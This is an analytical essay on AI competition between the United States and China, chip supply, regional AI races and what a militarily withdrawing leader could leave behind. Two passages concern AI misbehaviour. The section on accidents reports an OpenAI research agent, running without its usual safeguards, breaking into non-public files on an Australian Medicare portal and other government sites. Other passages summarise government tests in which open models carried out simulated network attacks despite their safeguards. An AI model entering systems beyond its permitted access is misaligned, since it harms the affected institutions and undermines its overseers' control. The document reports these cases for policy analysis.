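The two kinds of estimate can both be right, because leading models now score close to the maximum on many public tests, which can hide differences in ability. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent on one mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test that asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times better, so if the Chinese model had an even chance of solving a task, the American one would solve it more than nine times in ten.

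The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months instead of the eight CAISI estimated. CAISI is an agency of one of the competitors, so it has an interest in the result, but its estimate deserves more weight because it chose its tests before it saw the scores.

China has stayed this close with far less computing power; 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in AI computing at roughly 16 to 1. This is partly because following is easier than leading. Chinese developers can copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and can train their models on answers from American models, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow in this way.

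The length of the lead therefore depends partly on American policy. Since 19 November 2026, Chinese companies have needed licences to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects to release major models every year or more, instead of every six months, if it loses all such access. Another, Z.AI, has already postponed its next flagship, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. This would reverse the trend from earlier in the year, when Britain's AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking ability had shrunk from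 the six to ten months measured through most of 2025.

A seven-month lead in AI models is weak evidence of a lead in weapons. Armed forces usually take years to buy and learn to use new equipment, so a better model may not make an army stronger before the rival has a similar one. The lead would matter much more if the newest models could speed up AI research, because a small lead could then grow. It would also matter more in hacking, where a state can use a new model at once.

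Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy instead of building AGI, and that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. If he is right, China could fall further behind in the best models and still gain as much from AI in its factories and armed forces.

### Defence at home, foreign labour and force from a distance

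The most obvious argument for leaving is that AI would make the leader easier to defend. The United States needs little help against invasion, since it has an ocean on either side and thousands of nuclear weapons. It is much less protected against long-range missiles. Its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California were built to stop a small attack by a state such as North Korea, while Russia and China each have hundreds of warheads. AI might improve interceptor guidance or missile tracking, but no measured lead in AI models amounts to a working missile defence.

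Oceans do not protect a country from hacking, and evidence from the summer of 2026 shows that the leader in AI was well ahead but still exposed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a new Chinese model from Moonshot on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But it completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to release its weights within days. The evaluators concluded that, once inside, it could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-run company would be harder to break into.

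A state that withdraws from other regions would therefore still have to protect its hospitals, banks and power companies from anyone who can download such a model. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should give priority to this kind of resilience and to countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They don't make American safety depend on winning the AI race. Their advice would suit a withdrawing state, though they did not write it for one.

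Another argument for leaving is that machines could replace foreign workers and materials. The leader's AI industry relies heavily on both. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later. Dependence on these researchers is not a reason to keep troops abroad, because they live in the United States and a change in immigration policy would affect them more than the closing of a base. Materials are a bigger problem, because China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted exports of several of them in 2025 after the United States raised tariffs.

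The most convincing argument that the leader could withdraw safely is that it could still strike from a distance, which doesn't depend on AI. The American bombers that struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 flew from Missouri and back. Iran retaliated against forces it could easily reach, firing missiles at the American base in Qatar. However, tankers, fighters and a submarine in the region supported the bombers, and a state that had fully withdrawn would have fewer of these nearby.

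Better long-range weapons could also undermine the peace that Monteiro expects a dominant power to enjoy after it disengages. In his theory, that peace depends on hostile minor powers no longer fearing the dominant power. If AI let the leader shut down a country's power grid or find its ruler's bunker from home, withdrawing its troops would reassure hostile governments much less. Monteiro did not consider this possibility, but it follows from his argument that a hostile state arms when it cannot be sure what a much stronger state will do.

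### Chips from a region the leader would leave

American AI depends on advanced chips that the United States mostly buys from Taiwan. TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, has made advanced chips in Arizona since about the end of 2024, but it introduces its newest methods in Taiwan, and in 2025 it still sent AI chips from Arizona to Taiwan for final assembly. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A complete withdrawal would end American protection for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

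A war over Taiwan would leave the leader with the chips it already owned but stop most new ones from arriving. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in AI ability takes several times more computing power than the last. The war's effect on the lead depends on who gets Taiwan's chips afterwards.

Suppose the leader has 160 units of computing power and its rival has 10, the 16-to-1 ratio that 80,000 Hours gives. Suppose also, using invented figures, that each year the leader gets 130 units from Taiwan's factories and 30 from other factories, while the rival gets 10 from its own.

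| Taiwan's chips | Leader after two years | Rival after two years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still go to the leader | 480 | 30 | 16 to 1 |
| Go to nobody | 220 | 30 | About 7 to 1 |
| Go to the rival | 220 | 290 | Rival ahead |

If a war destroyed the factories, the leader would progress much more slowly but would still be well ahead. It would lose its lead only if the chips went to the rival, which could happen without a war. Without American protection, Taiwan might make terms with Beijing and sell to whomever Beijing chose. The last row is an extreme case, because the factories would still need American design software, Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and those countries could cut them off. But doing so would require the kind of cooperation among allies that a complete withdrawal ends.

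The White House's 2025 strategy named Taiwan's chip industry as one reason to care about the island, though it put more weight on Taiwan's position in the Pacific. The country leading in AI could reduce its dependence on Taiwan's chips by building factories at home before it withdrew. That would take years and many billions of dollars, and Taiwan has an interest in keeping its best factories, since other countries' need for them is one of its few assurances of help.

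### Sabotage by a rival that fears falling behind

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no state could safely try to dominate through AI, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say a rival could start with covert hacking and go as far as bombing data centres.

RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines the proposal. One weakness is that it depends on attacking first, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. That makes the scheme closer to the preventive war in the two-period oilfield example, in which the declining side strikes because it expects to be weaker later. A critic in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to basing safety on threats of preventive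 war and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

The danger of preventive attack depends heavily on what governments believe about AI. Import AI summarized RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Leaders who expect modest economic gains from AI have little reason to bomb a data centre, but they have a strong reason if they expect it to make a disarming strike on their nuclear weapons possible, even if they are wrong. That prospect would remove the security the weapons give them.

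None of these works addresses whether bringing troops home would make sabotage more or less likely. A simple example suggests it could do either. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader became dominant, thinks there is a 30 percent chance of this, and believes sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. Sabotage is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 to the rival. If it expects to lose 10 through retaliation, it goes ahead. Now suppose a withdrawal persuades the rival that a dominant leader would mostly leave it alone, so it would lose only 60. Sabotage is then worth 9, and the rival holds back. But if the withdrawal also lowers the rival's expected loss from retaliation to 8, because the leader no longer has bases nearby, the rival goes ahead.

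A lead of several months gives a rival little reason to run this risk, because it can expect to catch up. It has more reason if the gap widens quickly, or if the leader seems months away from something the rival could never match. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection that includes one by Fearon, discusses whether the worst danger comes in the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. In either case, a leader that withdrew during the race would still be racing. It could reduce the danger without withdrawing, by slowing down or letting inspectors in.

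The leader might also attack its rivals. A paper summarised in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies the preventive actions that either side might take against the other's AI programme, and considers how a state that had reached AGI would respond to challenges to its new dominance. If it responded by sabotaging its rivals, it would no longer be disengaged in Monteiro's sense, even with all its soldiers at home.

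### Whether withholding chips and models counts as staying

Monteiro's conditions for complete disengagement cover alliances, guarantees and troops, and he did not mention export controls. But controls meant to keep China behind in AI are an attempt to maintain the global distribution of power, so by his definition a state that kept them would not have disengaged.

The controls differ in how far they interfere with other countries. A state that declined to sell its best models to any foreigner would be keeping its own property, and could argue that it was leaving the rest of the world alone. It might also be acting out of concern for safety and security, which led the Trump administration to debate how to release Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). ChinaTalk expects longer delays before release to preserve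 the American lead, since Chinese developers would have less to learn from. The November rule interferes much more because it governs what companies may do with data centres in other countries. Moonshot has since looked for computing power in Europe, so enforcing the rule may mean putting pressure on European governments.

A leader that dropped the controls would probably lose much of its lead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's AI abilities into those it developed at home and those it got from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and purchases of training material. Its subject is whether the United States could slow its own AI development without China catching up, but the division also matters for a withdrawal, because the second group would grow if the leader stopped policing it.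 ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that following American work is already worth about seven months to China, even with controls in place.

A government might plan to withdraw once its lead was so large that it no longer needed controls. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She inferred from the policies they favoured that they thought a larger lead was always better. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. Officials who feel this way about slowing down are unlikely to feel safer about giving up both their controls and their alliances.

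Keeping the controls on AI need not draw the leader into war, because they target nuclear-armed China, while Monteiro expects an engaged unipole to fight hostile minor powers. Military competition with China is more likely. Monteiro thinks China's military restraint depends on the United States letting China's economy grow. If he is right, controls on a technology that China wants to use throughout its economy give it a reason to abandon that restraint.

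The American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack in 1941 is a warning against relying too much on this reasoning. But China's nuclear weapons make war far more dangerous for both sides. China also makes its own chips, though worse ones, so a chip embargo leaves it much less desperate than Japan was without oil.

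## Regional AI races after a withdrawal

A leader that could withdraw safely might still leave the states it had protected in danger. In a regional AI race, neighbouring states compete to acquire more capable AI, especially for military use, and each fears falling behind. Monteiro did not write about AI, but his argument applies to it, because neighbours that arm after losing a protector would have the same reason to buy targeting software as to buy tanks.

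A government buying or using an AI system because its neighbour had one would be better evidence of a race than heavy spending on AI, because governments also want AI for economic growth and prestige. The Middle East and Northeast Asia still have American protection, and South Asia never had much. The evidence therefore shows which AI systems neighbours already have and how they have used them, but not what they would do after a withdrawal.

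### What neighbours already have

Most of the large AI projects in these regions depend on American chips. The chip numbers in the table come mostly from announcements, and installing that many can take years.

| Country | Computing power | National models | Main outside supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 38,000 chips in a subsidised pool | Sarvam's models for Indian languages | United States |
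| Pakistan | No pool of similar size | None of similar size | China, mainly for weapons |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Fanar | United States |
| United Arab Emirates | A first licence for up to 35,000 chips in 2025, and a very large campus planned | Falcon | United States |
| Saudi Arabia | A first licence for up to 35,000 chips in 2025 | ALLaM | United States |
| South Korea | More than 260,000 chips promised by Nvidia in 2025 | A government contest among several companies | United States |
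| Japan | Subsidised data centres | A government plan to fund domestic models | United States |

The newest of these deals is Qatar's, for chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). (SI, or "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may receive up to 100,000 of the chips, and American companies would run the other 200,000 in data centres in Qatar. If American troops left, American companies would still control two-thirds of the chips unless Qatar seized them.

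**South Asia** comes closest to being a region without a protector. Its two main rivals, India and Pakistan, exchanged strikes for four days in May 2025, and both sent large numbers of drones across the border. India said that Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area until they find a target. Many military drones follow a set route or a pilot's commands, so their number is a poor measure of AI use. In October 2025 an Indian general said that the army had used AI during the fighting to combine intelligence and locate Pakistani weapons, and claimed about 94 percent accuracy, a figure the army has a reason to exaggerate.

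India and Pakistan are competing in drones, but the claim that they are in a wider AI race is mostly unsupported. After the ceasefire, India's drone industry expected the government to roughly triple its spending on drones. India began subsidising computing power in 2024, before the fighting, largely to help its own companies. Pakistan buys about four-fifths of its imported weapons from China, so it is more likely to acquire military AI inside Chinese aircraft and missiles than to develop its own. India would then be competing with Chinese industry as well as with Pakistan.

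The Middle East has seen much more use of AI in war. Israel has used software to propose targets in Gaza since 2023, and the Associated Press reported that Israel used AI to sort intelligence and choose targets before it attacked Iran in June 2025. American newspapers reported in March 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude to help select targets in Iran. Israeli and American officials say that people make the final decision to strike, but outsiders cannot tell how long they spend on each target.

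The Iran war also made AI infrastructure a target. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that states can reach their neighbours' data centres, which are large, fragile and hard to hide. But the war had already begun, so the attacks are not an example of a state striking to stop a neighbour's progress in AI.

The Gulf monarchies compete for chips, investors and customers, and several have their own national AI company and model. There is little public evidence that fear of one another's armies drives this commercial rivalry. The region's clearest military competition is between Israel and Iran. Israel has the advantage, partly because Iran cannot legally buy advanced American chips.

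**Northeast Asia** has far more computing power but has had no recent war, so nobody knows how its armed forces would use AI in combat. North Korea's state media reported in 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. Japan's 2026 defence budget included about ¥100 billion for a coastal defence system built around drones. South Korea is automating its forces too, but it would need to do so even if North Korea were not, because a shortage of young men to conscript has shrunk its armed forces by about a fifth in six years.

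South Korea and Japan show no sign of a military AI race with each other. If American forces left, the two countries would find it harder to reassure each other about software than about other weapons. An army can redirect a targeting program from one neighbour to another without moving anything, whereas a tank brigade facing a neighbour's border is a visible sign of hostility.

### How a departure could start a race

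An ally that loses its protector and can't safely build nuclear weapons may turn to AI instead, because it is cheaper and no international inspectors look for it. That secrecy is dangerous, since inspections made war less likely in Meirowitz and colleagues' model. An outside power with officers on a base can do some of an inspector's work. The officers would learn less about software on a military computer than about aircraft, but probably more than the neighbours could learn alone.

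A region without an outside power would also lack a mediator. American officials telephoned both India and Pakistan before their ceasefire of May 2025, though their role in arranging it is disputed. If neighbours suspected each other's AI systems of starting incidents, they would need a mediator both sides trusted.

A departing leader might also lose its influence as a supplier. Qatar must meet security requirements for physical and remote access to the chips, and its data centres must check who their customers are. The US Department of Commerce plans to monitor compliance continuously. A government that lost interest in the Gulf could still sell chips there but would have less reason to check what happened to them. China might replace it as a supplier and set different conditions, or none. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* reports that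 Chinese companies such as Huawei have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America.

There are also good reasons to expect a slow race or none. Pakistan spends about $9 billion a year on its armed forces, less than Qatar's chips alone would cost. Few states could train a leading model, and researchers with the skills to do so can earn more in the United States. The states that can best afford a race in advanced AI, such as Japan, South Korea and the Gulf monarchies, show the least sign of racing one another in military AI.

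Poorer states could still join a cheaper AI race. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones it used against Russian airfields in June 2025 switched to AI guidance when they lost their signal. Such drones need a camera and a small chip rather than a data centre, so after a withdrawal, neighbours such as India and Pakistan would be more likely to compete in drones, air defence and hacking than in training the most advanced models.

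### What withholding technology could achieve

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how much the leader could do to prevent a race by refusing to export its best models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by four months on average. That lag equalled 8 points on its index of general ability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

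Open models can take longer than the average to match a particular closed model. In the data behind the May estimate, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. On 70 tasks that each tested a specific skill, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's whole network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI put less weight on the network result because it rests on fewer tests, and warned against applying its findings to other abilities.

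The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models might be growing again. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured big jumps in two closed models in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and could not predict whether open models would match them. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar finding for Kimi K3, a newer open model, from British and American tests built on 41 flaws in Chrome.

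Public tests may also understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch AI's index understated it by as much, the average lag would be closer to eight months than four. By any of these estimates, refusing to share the best closed models would delay a regional race by less than a year.

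Withholding models would not favour either side, since two neighbours can download the same open model on the same day. UK AISI points out that nobody can withdraw or monitor a model once its weights are public, and that users can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks in the British and American tests.

Poor states could also afford to use AI for cyberattacks. In UK AISI's tests, one simulated attack on a network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could develop working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

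The leader could do more by withholding chips, because a neighbour can copy a model in hours but cannot copy a chip factory. This works only while no other supplier fills the gap. The leader could also make its own models harder to learn from. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following American work suggests this might double the delay. But open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's systems broke into it. Slowing the spread of open models would therefore leave some of the leader's former allies with weaker defences.

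The United States has not tried very hard to control open models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for checking advanced models for hacking risks reportedly does not cover open models.

### Escalation, early attack and accidents

AI could make a crisis move faster than governments can manage. The Kargil war lasted more than two months after India discovered the Pakistani soldiers, which gave Nawaz Sharif time to fly to Washington. When India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, the fighting lasted four days. Missiles and drones are enough to explain the difference, and there is no evidence that AI contributed. But software that proposes targets in seconds would leave even less time for diplomacy, and a government facing a swarm of drones might let its defences fire without human approval. An outside mediator needs hours to reach both leaders, and longer if it has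 closed its embassies and bases.

A state might also attack before its rival gains an advantage from AI. In the two-period oilfield example, A attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.7 to below 0.4. A lead of a few months in AI models is unlikely to change the odds of a war that much, but governments act on forecasts, which may be wrong. Suppose A thinks that B's AI programme will either succeed, cutting A's chance of winning tomorrow to 0.2, or fail, leaving it at 0.7. A can get 10 tomorrow if the programme succeeds and 60 if it fails. A therefore attacks today if it thinks success is more than 60 percent likely, because peace is then worth less than the 130 it expects from war. Boasts by B's officials, or by companies trying to sell their products, could push A's estimate above 60 percent.

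Open models reduce the danger that a state falling behind in AI will attack its rival. Such a state can usually catch up in software within months, which is safer than attacking. Catching up is harder if its neighbour has 300,000 advanced chips and it has none, so selling chips to one side of a rivalry is more likely than a gap in models to tempt the other side to attack.

Accidents can happen even when neither side wants a war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. India took two days to admit the mistake. Nobody died, and Pakistan did not retaliate. Human error caused the launch, and India dismissed three officers. Automated weapons can introduce other errors. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both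 crew members. An army that rushed a new system into service to keep up with a neighbour would have less time to find such faults.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can also cause accidents away from the battlefield. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails released in parliament. The agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institution, then opened both public and non-public files on the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

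OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after it happened, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable". He ordered investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. OpenAI's agents had entered at least five Australian government sites, and the company had told more than 100 organisations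 worldwide about such incidents.

This was a minor intrusion into the systems of a close ally. Kwon said it was "not super-sophisticated", and Australia could call OpenAI and get answers. India and Pakistan would have much more trouble settling a similar case. A Pakistani ministry that found an Indian company's agent in its files would probably assume India was spying, and an Indian explanation three months later would convince few people. An outside power that both trusted might be able to examine the evidence.

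The incident also weakens the idea that a power can insulate itself by withdrawing. The agent belonged to an American company, and the breach involved no American soldiers or alliances. If a similar agent entered an Iranian government network after the United States had left the Middle East, Iran would have reason to treat the breach as an American attack and to keep fearing the United States. That fear would undermine the peace that Monteiro predicts for a disengaged unipole. An agent from a regional AI race could also enter American systems. A power could therefore bring every soldier home and still have disputes with distant governments, as long as AI agents could reach across borders.

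### What a departing leader could leave behind

A departing leader could try to reduce these dangers before it left, but some arrangements for doing so would require it to stay involved, which would make its withdrawal incomplete by Monteiro's standard.

| Arrangement | What the leader must keep doing | Is it compatible with complete disengagement? |
|---|---|---|
| AI access tied to safety conditions | Inspect, and cut off buyers who break the rules | Only if it does not try to preserve the balance of power |
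| A guarantee limited to AI-enabled attack | Be ready to retaliate | No |
| A regional agreement | Nothing, once the neighbours have signed | Yes |
| The American AI export programme | Sell and promote American technology | Mostly, apart from the controls aimed at China |

The leader could sell AI on condition that buyers test it properly, keep people in charge of weapons and report accidents. Qatar accepted conditions in return for chips, but the published ones cover who can use the chips, not how its armed forces use AI. Buyers can also run open models on the same chips, whatever they have promised about American models. The leader keeps some influence if it delivers the chips in stages, because a government waiting for next year's delivery has a reason to comply. It loses that influence once the last chips arrive or a rival supplier offers similar ones.

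Under a guarantee limited to AI-enabled attack, the leader would promise help only if a neighbour used AI to attack. NATO offers a rough precedent, since its members have said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their promise of collective defence and that they would decide case by case. In 2022 Albania considered invoking that promise after a cyberattack it blamed on Iran, but broke off diplomatic relations instead. A limited guarantee would commit the leader to less than a full one, and it might discourage the attacks neighbours fear most.

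The objection is that nobody could apply the guarantee with confidence. Most armed forces will soon use some AI in every attack, so the guarantee would either cover every war or depend on an argument about software. The Australian case suggests that discovering an AI system's involvement can be slow, even when the victim and the company are on good terms. Such vague limits would also invite the kind of disagreement between client and attacker that caused a war in the oilfield example. An enemy could also avoid the guarantee by attacking without AI.

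Once regional agreements exist, they do not need an outside power to sustain them. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including in January 2026, eight months after they had fought. Neighbours could make similar promises about data centres, or agree to report within a day when an AI system crosses a border by mistake. This would require little trust, because both sides would lose from an accidental war.

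Such agreements are weak because they usually cover only what both sides can see. India and Pakistan can identify a reactor from a satellite photograph, but neither can check from outside whether a drone chooses its own targets. Their 2005 agreement to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles did not cover cruise missiles, so it did not help in 2022. Wider statements require even less of governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that 22 countries, including Australia, signed a joint statement in September 2026 calling for global oversight of AI development, but that call does not commit the neighbours in any region to inspect one another.

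The American AI export programme is the only one of the four already operating on a large scale. President Trump set it up by executive order in July 2025. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose packages of American AI for foreign buyers. Each package had to include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The groups had submitted 78 proposals by July (International Trade Administration, 2026), and on 16 November the Commerce Department chose the first 33.

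*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu". The sellers get faster decisions on export licences and help getting federal finance. From 30 November, companies can apply to sell single products as part of a particular deal. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* points out that selection brings government support but not a contract, so the 33 groups may sell very little.

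The programme could give a departing United States some lasting influence, especially where it sells services instead of equipment. Salesforce, one of the chosen companies, offers a package that runs on its own cloud, using American infrastructure. A buyer would lose that service if Salesforce cut it off, whereas a buyer of chips would still have them.

But the programme's purpose is commercial. Free Press Journal reports that its stated objectives are to expand foreign markets for American companies and support American technological leadership. Under it, those companies could sell similar packages to two hostile neighbours. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration must treat the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not as a way to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If it only approves such deals,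 it would give Washington little influence that American companies did not already have.

The controls that come with these sales are aimed at China. The Commerce Department announced the November licensing rule for overseas data centres on the same day it named the 33 groups. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report, adds that the rule extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and repeals a wider system of limits that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025. Rules like these can keep American chips away from Chinese companies, but they don't stop two countries that receive the chips from using them against each other.

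*US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, August 2026) reports that the State Department has a separate programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with America's allies. Complete disengagement would end those alliances. A leader that kept offering such terms after it left would need another reason to favour some buyers, and neighbours who received worse terms might take the difference as a sign of which side it still supported.
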